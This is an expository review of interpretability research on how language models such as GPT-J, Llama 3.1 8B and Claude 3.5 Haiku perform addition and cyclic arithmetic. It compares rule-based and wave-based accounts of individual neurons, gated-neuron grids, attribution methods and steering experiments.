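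In Llama3-8B, the main model studied, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position. From about layer 16 on, a linear classifier can extract the answer from that position. To find the neurons responsible for the answer, the researchers overwrote one neuron at a time with its value from another prompt and measured the change in the answer's probability. The top 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The top neurons differed between operations, so the researchers used a separate set of 3,200 for each one.

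The researchers then looked through the activation grids and defined five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | hundreds digit 1, units digit 2 |
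| Identical operands | a = b | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of two to four values | 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm matches neurons to rules. For a rule that covers k prompts, it takes the k prompts on which a neuron's value is highest and computes the share that satisfy the rule. The neuron matches the rule if that share is at least 0.6, and it can match several rules. For neurons that promote answers directly, the algorithm first multiplies each activation by the neuron's effect on the logit of the correct answer. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

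The threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the rule "the first operand is even" would score about 0.5, because about half of all prompts satisfy that rule. For "the result ends in 5", an unrelated neuron would score only about 0.1.

Two ablation experiments tested whether the matched neurons matter. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons for a given rule to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that satisfied the rule, and by less on other prompts. In the second, they chose the neurons separately for each prompt. Removing neurons whose rules applied to the prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions saved early in training.

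These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter on the prompts where they respond most strongly, but weaker evidence that a rule describes what a neuron computes. Setting a neuron to zero makes the biggest difference where its activation is highest, and the algorithm used those same prompts to assign the rules. A wave-shaped neuron would show the same pattern. Replacing each neuron's activation with one value where its rule holds and another where it doesn't would be a more informative test.

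The model's mistakes also suggest that the strength of each neuron's response matters, which yes-or-no rules leave out. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

### Fitting neurons with waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the other approach in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its neurons aren't gated.

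They first examined how GPT-J represents a single number. A Fourier transform of the residual stream over the numbers 0 to 360 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They left out 361, although GPT-J has a token for it, because 360 has more divisors. When they included 361 in the sweep, they could no longer identify the peak at period 2. They acknowledged this weakness and relied on later interventions to confirm that the model uses period 2. They also added period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

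They model a number as a straight line plus one circle for each of the four periods, and call this shape a helix. To test it, they ran a sum with the wrong first operand and replaced that operand's vector with the helix's fitted vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. Fitting with the same number of principal components instead gave 6.13, and a polynomial gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

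For a neuron's pre-activation, they used the same ingredients three times, once each for a, b and a + b:

z(a, b) = sum over t = a, b, a + b of [ c(t) · t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c(T, t) · cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T) ]

This formula has 27 coefficients, four of which are redundant when a and b are whole numbers. Each wave completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 99, so the waves' variances add, as they do in the Fourier transform of a modular grid.

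Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted formulas to the pre-activations of the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of GPT-J's total. With every other neuron held at its average, the model solved 80% of the prompts. It kept roughly three quarters of that performance when the fitted formulas replaced the neurons' pre-activations.

The waves therefore capture much but not all of what these neurons contribute, whereas replacing most of the neurons in the 113 network with formulas did not reduce accuracy. The missing quarter could be noise in thousands of imperfect fits, or structure that the four periods can't express. The fits were better for the more influential neurons, which supports the formula.

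Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mostly follow the waves in a and b, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly follow the waves in a + b. The researchers suspect that the earlier neurons multiply waves as in the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate this step. Their evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B. They suggest that its gated neurons allow other methods of adding, and note that the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study look different from those in GPT-J.

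GPT-J's errors fit the wave account well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. If the four waves contribute equally to each answer's score, the right answer scores 4, an answer off by 1 scores 1.12, and an answer off by 10 scores 3.81, because only the wave of period 100 differs between it and the right answer. An answer off by 100 would tie with the right answer, so the straight line has to rule it out. But rules would lead to similar errors. If some neurons determine the last digit and others determine the rough size, a small error in the size makes the answer wrong by 10.

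### One stripe, two descriptions

Suppose a neuron responds most strongly when a + b ends in 5, so that its grid shows a diagonal stripe every ten cells. The table compares several responses that could produce such stripes:

| Last digit of a + b | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "ends in 5" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave of period 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
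| The same wave minus 0.9, after ReLU | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fit to the rule with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |

The wave of period 10 would get a perfect score from Nikankin and colleagues' matching algorithm, because it is highest on exactly the prompts whose sums end in 5, and the algorithm doesn't account for how the response falls off for sums ending in 4 and 6. A neuron whose response rises with a + b would also score close to 1 on a rule for the highest range of results. The 91% figure is therefore no evidence against waves or straight lines.

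The wave formula has the opposite limitation, because its periods of 2, 5 and 10 explain 56% of the variance of the perfect rule. The other 44% comes from periods of 3⅓ and 2½, which are necessary for a sharp stripe but missing from the formula. So a neuron that fits the formula only partly may be following a rule, even if its strongest waves have the expected periods.

As the third row shows, a neuron can also follow a wave before its nonlinear function and a rule after it. This could explain much of the disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted pre-activations while Nikankin and colleagues classified activations. For even and odd numbers, the two descriptions are equivalent. A wave of period 2 takes only two values on whole numbers, so it is the same function as the rule "is even", apart from its scale and offset.

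GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so recording both quantities over the same sums could settle the question for individual neurons. Averaging each quantity over all sums with the same last digit would show whether the response at 4 and 6 is near 81% of the peak or near zero. A test that replaces activations could then compare a rule with a thresholded wave that has the same number of coefficients.

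A wider sweep can also help distinguish a range rule from a wave. Over operands from 0 to 99, a single hump around 50 could be a range rule or one cycle of a wave with period 100. Over 0 to 300, the wave would peak again at 150 and 250. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. A range describes this neuron better than a wave of period 100, which would also peak near 65 and 265.

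Extending the sweep to three-digit numbers makes the results harder to interpret. In GPT-J, the representations of numbers jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A neuron that stops following a wave at 100 might just be receiving a different kind of input.

### Operand plots of learned features

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew similar grids, called operand plots, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", again with numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded activity at the "=" sign. The plots show learned features instead of neurons. These features come from a replacement model, a transcoder like the one Goodfire used on GPT-2. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

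Features that respond to one operand or to the sum produce the familiar stripes. Between the operand features and the sum features are what the researchers call lookup-table features. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and its plot is a regular lattice of dots.

For 36 + 59, the researchers traced two main routes to the answer. One combines the rough sizes of the numbers to give a sum near 92, and the other looks up 6 + 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Doing the same for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92, so the interventions don't cleanly substitute one digit for another.

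A simple argument explains why the lookup step is needed. If a unit's pre-activation is a function of a plus a function of b, then

z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

A unit that detects a sum of 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A layer that receives the operands separately therefore can't detect an exact sum in one step. It can detect a particular pair of digits, and a later layer can collect all the pairs with the same sum. This matches how these steps are split between GPT-J's earlier and later layers.

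Lookup grids are also where the choice between pre-activation and activation matters most. The wave formula explains only about 15% of the variance in a perfect grid for "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9", because most of that grid depends on combinations other than the sum. Yet two waves and a threshold are enough to produce the same dots:

ReLU( cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) − 1.85 )

The two cosines add up to 2 when both digits match and to at most 1.81 otherwise. Waves would fit this unit perfectly before ReLU but badly after it.

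A feature's grid is less direct evidence about the model than a neuron's grid, because the feature is part of a trained approximation of the model, which for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Researchers can overwrite a neuron and run the rest of the network unchanged, but they have to test each claim based on a feature by intervening in the original model, as they did for 36 + 59.

The replacement model's training probably also favours rules, because it pushes the model to use few features at once. Ten features, one for each last digit, need only one active feature per sum, whereas wave-shaped features would each be active on about half of the sums. The replacement model could therefore turn waves in the original network into digit rules. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. But some features,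 such as one for sums that begin with 9, have no natural description in waves of a few periods, so the rules are probably not just a product of the method.

Haiku also uses the feature for 6 + 9 outside arithmetic prompts. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the year for volume 36 must end in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The operand plot doesn't show that Haiku uses the feature in citations, but a reader can predict from the plot what the feature does there.

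### Plotting effect instead of activation

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same kinds of unit among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also used all 10,000 sums, but each cell of their heatmaps shows attribution, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the output:

attribution = activation × change in the output score per unit of activation

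The output score is the sum of the five highest logits. To compute the second factor, they fix the attention weights, the normalising scales and part of each gated neuron's nonlinear function at their values for that prompt. This simplifies the network enough that a single backward pass gives every neuron's contribution.

For every possible last digit, the researchers found at least one neuron whose attribution separates sums ending in that digit from the rest. They scored each neuron by the chance that a random sum ending in the digit has a higher attribution than a random sum that doesn't. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, and the best for 4, the hardest digit, scored 0.939. Neurons for the tens digit gave noisier grids, and the researchers suggest that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

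As a control, they looked for neurons that follow the sum's remainder after division by other numbers. They found almost none apart from one neuron for 2 and one for 5, and the scores for divisors that share no factor with 10 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues did keep divisors such as 7 and 13 in their list of rules, after dropping larger ones that no neuron matched. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because that list covers operands as well as results, and all four arithmetic operations.

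An attribution grid can differ from an activation grid because the second factor also varies from cell to cell. For a neuron that acts directly on the logit of the correct answer, attribution is roughly

n(a, b) · u(a + b)

where n is the activation and u is the neuron's fixed output pattern, as in the greater-than grids. Suppose the neuron has activation 1 on every prompt and its output weights raise only answers that end in 5. The activation grid is then blank, while the attribution grid has a sharp stripe every ten cells. The neuron has detected nothing about the sum, and the pattern comes entirely from the output weights.

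The matching algorithm in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* has the same weakness for neurons that promote answers directly, because it multiplies activations by logits before comparing the product with a rule. It would classify a neuron that is always on and raises the logits of answers from 150 to 180 as a range detector.

The multiplication can also make a wave look more like a rule. If the activation is a wave of period 10 after ReLU and the output weights follow the same wave, the activation is 1.00 at the peak, 0.81 one digit away and 0.31 two digits away, while the attribution at the same points is 1.00, 0.65 and 0.10. The distortion is greater when activations are negative, as they can be in a gated neuron. Where the activation and the output weight are both negative, their product is positive, so a neuron with period 10 produces attribution stripes with period 5. Arora and colleagues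 treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which would separate the two sets of stripes.

They also add up each neuron's attribution over all positions in the prompt. At the position of the first number, a neuron's activation can't depend on the second number, b, which comes later in the prompt, but its attribution can, because b affects how later layers use the activation.

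A neuron may also have a striped activation grid and a blank attribution grid if nothing downstream uses its output on this task. Its attribution will also be too low if it acts by changing where later heads attend, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. An activation grid is therefore the right plot for finding what a neuron responds to, and an attribution grid for finding the sums on which it helps. Plotting both, along with the output weights, would show where a stripe comes from.

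### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Many researchers switched from neurons to learned features because they believed single neurons mix too many unrelated roles. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly by using the layer's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When they used the neurons' activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units to explain how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. With their attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough, and neurons did as well as learned features. The benchmark tests grammar, so the result supports using neurons in general more than it supports any particular account of addition.

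There is contrary evidence from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that the components gave more complete and more understandable explanations. Principal components have a built-in advantage on completeness, and AlexNet is very different from a language model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the neuron is always the natural unit.

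Two publications from late 2026 support analysing language models by their individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Anthropic, which had done much to popularise learned features, reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

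If these findings hold for the neurons involved in arithmetic, an operand grid is more informative, because it probably samples a neuron's main function rather than an accident of the prompt. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is a plausible example. Its negative activations single out sums that end in 7, with a score of 0.990. An automatic description of the same activations, based on ordinary text, mentions years ending in 7 in passages about US presidents and historical timelines. Both results fit a single function involving numbers that end in 7. The neuron's positive activations are associated, much less clearly, with sums ending in 6, so it can help to analyze the two signs separately.

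A neuron with one main role need not have a simple formula, and an easy name for that role may describe the neuron's response only loosely. "Ends in 7" could refer to a rule, a wave or a thresholded wave. Understanding each neuron also doesn't explain how the model adds. In GPT-J, it takes about 700 neurons to account for 80% of the direct effect that the 4,587 fitted neurons have on the answer. The quantity that matters may be a weighted combination of many neurons, like the ten combinations that the 113 network uses. A researcher can sweep such a combination in the same way as a single neuron.

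Neurons have a practical advantage over principal components for fitting formulas. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so in a model without gating, a formula for the pre-activation also determines the activation. A principal component of the activations mixes many neurons, and its value can't be computed from a single weighted sum of the layer's input.

The best way to check what a neuron seems to compute is to run a second sweep with inputs in a different format. Months would work because, according to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6, and converting 14 back to February.

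## Months, weekdays and hours in Llama: separating the two halves of a gated neuron

To find the month six months after August, a language model could convert August to 8 and add 6, or it could move six steps around a circle of twelve months. The circle was the natural guess, because small networks trained on modular addition use circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had also found circles of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When they moved a day or month to another point on its circle, the models' answers shifted towards the answer for the day or month at that point.

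In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) present evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds first and converts afterwards. They swept the inputs of four tasks: 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about hours on a 24-hour clock, and 10,000 plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. In the first three, one input is a starting point, such as August, and the other is an offset, such as six.

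### Fourteen, then February

The model's errors are evidence against the circle. With January counted as 1, the model correctly answers every months question whose sum is at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. A circle has no starting point, so passing December should be no harder than passing June.

To find where the answer forms, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream. Training adjusts these directions until copying a state's coordinates along them from one prompt to another changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Just before the feedforward layer of layer 18, at the last position, one set of directions carried the starting month and another carried the offset. After that layer, copying the starting month alone mostly failed, but a new set of directions carried the answer.

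The researchers then copied the model's state from months questions into plain addition questions. The model output the sum from the months question, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. When two months questions both had the answer September but had sums of 9 and 21, the model output 9 for one and 21 for the other. Even for months questions that the model normally gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model can therefore often add correctly but fail to convert the sum into a month.

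Feucht and colleagues don't explain how later layers do the conversion. They also couldn't work out how the model numbers the weekdays. States copied from weekday questions gave sums four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. A later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2.

### Choosing neurons by output direction

The directions that carry the answer also gave the researchers a way to choose neurons. For each neuron's output vector d, they computed

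write score = length of the part of d inside the answer subspace / length of d

where the answer subspace is the space that the learned directions span. It has 16 dimensions for addition, out of 4,096 in the residual stream, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye. For addition, 28 neurons in layer 18 exceeded it, or 0.2% of the layer. The counts were 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

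A neuron at the threshold has only 16% of its squared length inside the subspace, so it may also do other work. The score ignores activations too, so it can't show that a neuron is ever active. Arora and colleagues, working with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, used attribution instead, which depends on both weights and activations. Feucht and colleagues had to establish the importance of their neurons by ablation. For offsets of up to one cycle, accuracy was:

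| Task | Unchanged | The 28 neurons set to zero | All others in the layer set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% |

This is strong evidence that the 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to the four tasks. Reversing their signs hurts performance more than removing them, as expected if their outputs are waves, because a reversed wave raises the scores of wrong answers. For months questions with offsets from 13 to 24, removing the other neurons raised accuracy from 65% to 71%.

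The drop from 95% to 86% on addition comes mostly from sums of two large numbers. The researchers conclude that their threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods. The months task could not reveal such neurons because its sums only go up to 36, which is less than one cycle of a wave with period 50 or 100.

### Two grids for one neuron

Llama's neurons are gated, so each takes two readings of the rescaled residual stream x:

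gate: G = g · x

up: U = u · x

activation: n = SiLU(G) · U, where SiLU(G) = G / (1 + e^(−G))

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to G when G is large and positive, close to zero when G is large and negative, and never below −0.28. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated neurons into six classes by comparing the directions of their gate, up and output vectors. Neurons in one class, for example, remove from the stream the direction their gate responds to.

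Feucht and colleagues drew separate grids for G and U, with the starting point down the side and the offset along the top. In the activation grid alone, a value near zero could mean that the gate is closed or that U is near zero. A large negative activation is less ambiguous. SiLU is never very negative, so the gate must be open and U must be negative.

The separate grids also show where a multiplication happens. Suppose a neuron's activation follows cos(x) · cos(y), where x is a wave's angle for the starting point and y is its angle for the offset. The neuron might multiply the two cosines itself, taking one from the gate and the other from the up reading. Or attention might have multiplied them already, so that the product arrives through the up reading while the gate stays constant. The activation grid is the same in both cases, but the gate and up grids both have stripes only in the first.

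### Split and mixed neurons

Neuron 8887 is an example of what Feucht and colleagues call a split neuron. On the hours task, its gate grid has horizontal stripes, with high values when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its up grid has vertical stripes at offsets that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six or eleven hours. If a is the starting hour and b the offset, the activation is approximately

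n(a, b) = SiLU(G(a)) · U(b)

This is a function of one input multiplied by a function of the other. SiLU changes the shape of the first function but doesn't make it depend on the second input. The grid therefore has rank one, like the direct effects in the greater-than study, although here both axes are inputs.

Neuron 8409 has period 10 and is mixed, meaning its gate and up readings each respond to both inputs. Its up reading is negative for seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. The numbers in the last example have the same last digits, 7 and 6, as those in the first.

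The split design suits addition because a product of two waves contains a wave in the sum of the inputs. If SiLU passed the gate's wave through unchanged, the sum wave would account for half of the neuron's variance. That share falls as SiLU flattens more of the negative half of the gate's wave, down to about a quarter. This is still higher than in the earlier ReLU neuron, where the share was roughly a tenth.

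Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain that gated neurons behave approximately like products when their activations are large. They treat each neuron as two units, one that responds to the direction u + g and gives positive activations, and one that responds to u − g and gives negative ones. A short identity shows why this works:

G · U = ¼ · (G + U)² − ¼ · (G − U)²

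An ideal split neuron is thus equivalent to the difference between two squaring neurons like those in Gromov's hand-built network. The subtraction removes the terms that depend on only one input, which Gromov's network has to cancel across many neurons.

Mixed neurons can be just as useful. Take G = cos(x) − sin(y) and U = sin(x) + cos(y), and again ignore SiLU. Then

G · U = cos(x + y) + ½ · sin(2x) − ½ · sin(2y)

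This neuron has no difference wave, and the sum wave accounts for two thirds of its variance. Its output also contains two single-input terms that other neurons must cancel. Fitting waves to the gate and up grids of neuron 8409 would show whether its phases are similar to these.

Feucht and colleagues count 17 of the 28 neurons as split. They measured how much each half of a neuron reads from the directions for the starting hour and from those for the offset. They call a neuron split if, in each half, one measure is at least 1.5 times the other. This criterion doesn't require the two halves to read mainly from different inputs, so the 17 may include neurons whose halves both read mainly from the starting hour. The researchers made this count only on the hours task, but describe it as holding for cyclic tasks generally.

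On plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed. Neuron 12728, for example, is split on the cyclic tasks but less clearly so on addition. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the prompt places the two inputs in the residual stream. The search for directions is consistent with this explanation, since copying one input alone into another prompt worked in at least 93% of cases on the cyclic tasks but in only 62% to 64% on plain addition. "Split" therefore describes a neuron on a particular set of prompts. The account of one half per input is well supported for hours, but it doesn't explain how the same neurons add two plain numbers.

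### What averages over equal sums hide

Before drawing the grids, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum. The averages follow waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which extends the set of periods that earlier work had found in GPT-J. Each neuron also writes along directions that encode the sum with the same period as its average activation.

These averages help group neurons, but they make each neuron look as if it responds only to the sum. Neuron 8887 activates strongly for six hours after 15:00 but not for five hours after 16:00. Both sums are 21, so averaging merges the two cases. For an ideal product of waves, averaging over a full cycle removes the difference wave and leaves a perfect wave in a + b.

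The problem is easiest to see in the two neurons of period 2. Neuron 1712 responds only when both numbers are even, while neuron 10297 responds to an even number plus an odd one. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction within the answer subspace (cosine similarity 0.997), but neuron 1712's activations are always negative, so the two neurons push the residual stream in opposite directions.

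Suppose neuron 1712 has activation −1 when both numbers are even and 0 otherwise. About half of the pairs with an even sum consist of two odd numbers, so its average over even sums is about −0.5. A neuron with activation −0.5 on every even sum would have the same average. Averaging can also make the response appear to grow with the sum, although the neuron responds identically to every pair of even numbers. On the months task, the only pair that adds up to 2 is 1 + 1, so the average is 0. One of the three pairs that add up to 4 consists of even numbers, as do five of the eleven that add up to 12, so the averages are −0.33 and −0.45.

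The gate and up grids suggest why neuron 1712 barely responds to pairs of odd numbers. Its up reading is negative for most prompts and varies little, so the neuron's selectivity comes almost entirely from the gate. If the gate adds 1 for each even number and subtracts 1 for each odd one, it reads 2 for two even numbers, 0 for a mixed pair and −2 for two odd numbers. SiLU turns these into 1.76, 0 and −0.24. An additive reading like this can't be high for both even pairs and odd pairs but low for mixed pairs, for the same reason that a single unit in Claude 3.5 Haiku could not detect an exact sum.

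Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The parity neurons therefore help separate neighbouring answers, which the longer waves leave close together.

### Adding arrows

For each period T, Feucht and colleagues trained two linear probes on plain addition to recover the cosine and sine of 2π(a + b)/T from the residual stream. The two probe directions span a plane in which each remainder of a + b divided by T has its own angle. A neuron's output vector projects onto this plane as an arrow with a fixed direction. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses the arrow.

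An idealised example with period 5 shows how several neurons can together produce the correct angle. It uses three split neurons and the question "four hours after 18:00". One step is 72°, so 18 has the angle 216° and 4 has 288°. Each neuron subtracts its own phase from both angles and multiplies the cosines of the results. Its output arrow points at twice its phase.

| Phase | Gate wave | Up wave | Product | Direction of output arrow |
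|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0° |
| 60° | −0.91 | −0.67 | 0.61 | 120° |
| 120° | −0.10 | −0.98 | 0.10 | 240° |

The three scaled arrows add up to one of length 0.75 at 144°. That is two steps of 72°, which matches the remainder of 2 when 22 is divided by 5. No single neuron points at the answer. Because the difference waves cancel, the total has the same length and points at the correct remainder for every other pair of inputs too.

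SiLU would distort these products, but three more neurons can repair them. Each has the same output arrow as one of the first three and the opposite signs on its gate and up vectors. Each pair then gives an exact product:

SiLU(G) · U + SiLU(−G) · (−U) = G · U

Six neurons are therefore enough for an exact answer modulo 5. Llama also has six neurons with period 5, though they need not be arranged so neatly. When Feucht and colleagues fixed the offset and varied the starting hour, the sum of the six arrows rotated with the hour and pointed roughly at the correct remainder.

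Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an interactive version of the study, works through 6 + 8 in the same way. The result is 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 and 4 on the circle of period 10. Readers can hover over a cell in any neuron's grid to see which question produced that activation, and compare the grids across all four tasks.

When the problem is "four hours after 18:00", the arrows of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point in about the right direction, while those of periods 50 and 100 are close to zero. The four shorter periods all divide 20, so together they can't distinguish 22 from 2. Something outside these arrows has to rule out 02:00 as the answer. It could be one of the missing neurons with long periods, or information that reaches the answer through other layers.

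### Steering with the circles

To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues changed the sum encoded in the residual stream after layer 18. On a question such as "four months after March", they replaced the angles for 7 with those for 6, which should change the model's answer from July to June. On average this worked in all four tasks, even though they had trained the probes only on plain addition. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and steering still mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

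Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independently reproduced the probes and the steering and found that a factor of ten was too strong. Reducing it to five raised the share of prompts that gave the intended answer from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. Five times the natural radius is still far from a normal state, so the experiment shows that later layers can use these directions but is weaker evidence about how much they normally rely on them.

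Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions from the residual stream at layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% on weekdays and from 92% to 86% on addition, and Yudin could still find the same waves in other directions by training new probes. In another experiment, removing twelve freshly trained directions at the same layer cut weekday accuracy to about 25%. Yudin doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much of the answer depends on any one set of directions.

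The evidence is stronger for the neurons than for the circles. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three open transcoders, the learned substitutes for feedforward layers described earlier, for features that match the 28 neurons. Most of the features that write to the answer subspace matched these neurons in their input and output directions, and their grids looked similar. Removing the contributions of the matching features cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of the other features that write to the subspace had no strong effect.

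These experiments all used Llama 3.1 8B and questions that add an offset. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are, and they don't assume that other models use the same mechanism. Yudin's preliminary test of Qwen-2.5-7B, in which probes worked well only for periods 2 and 100, supports that caution.
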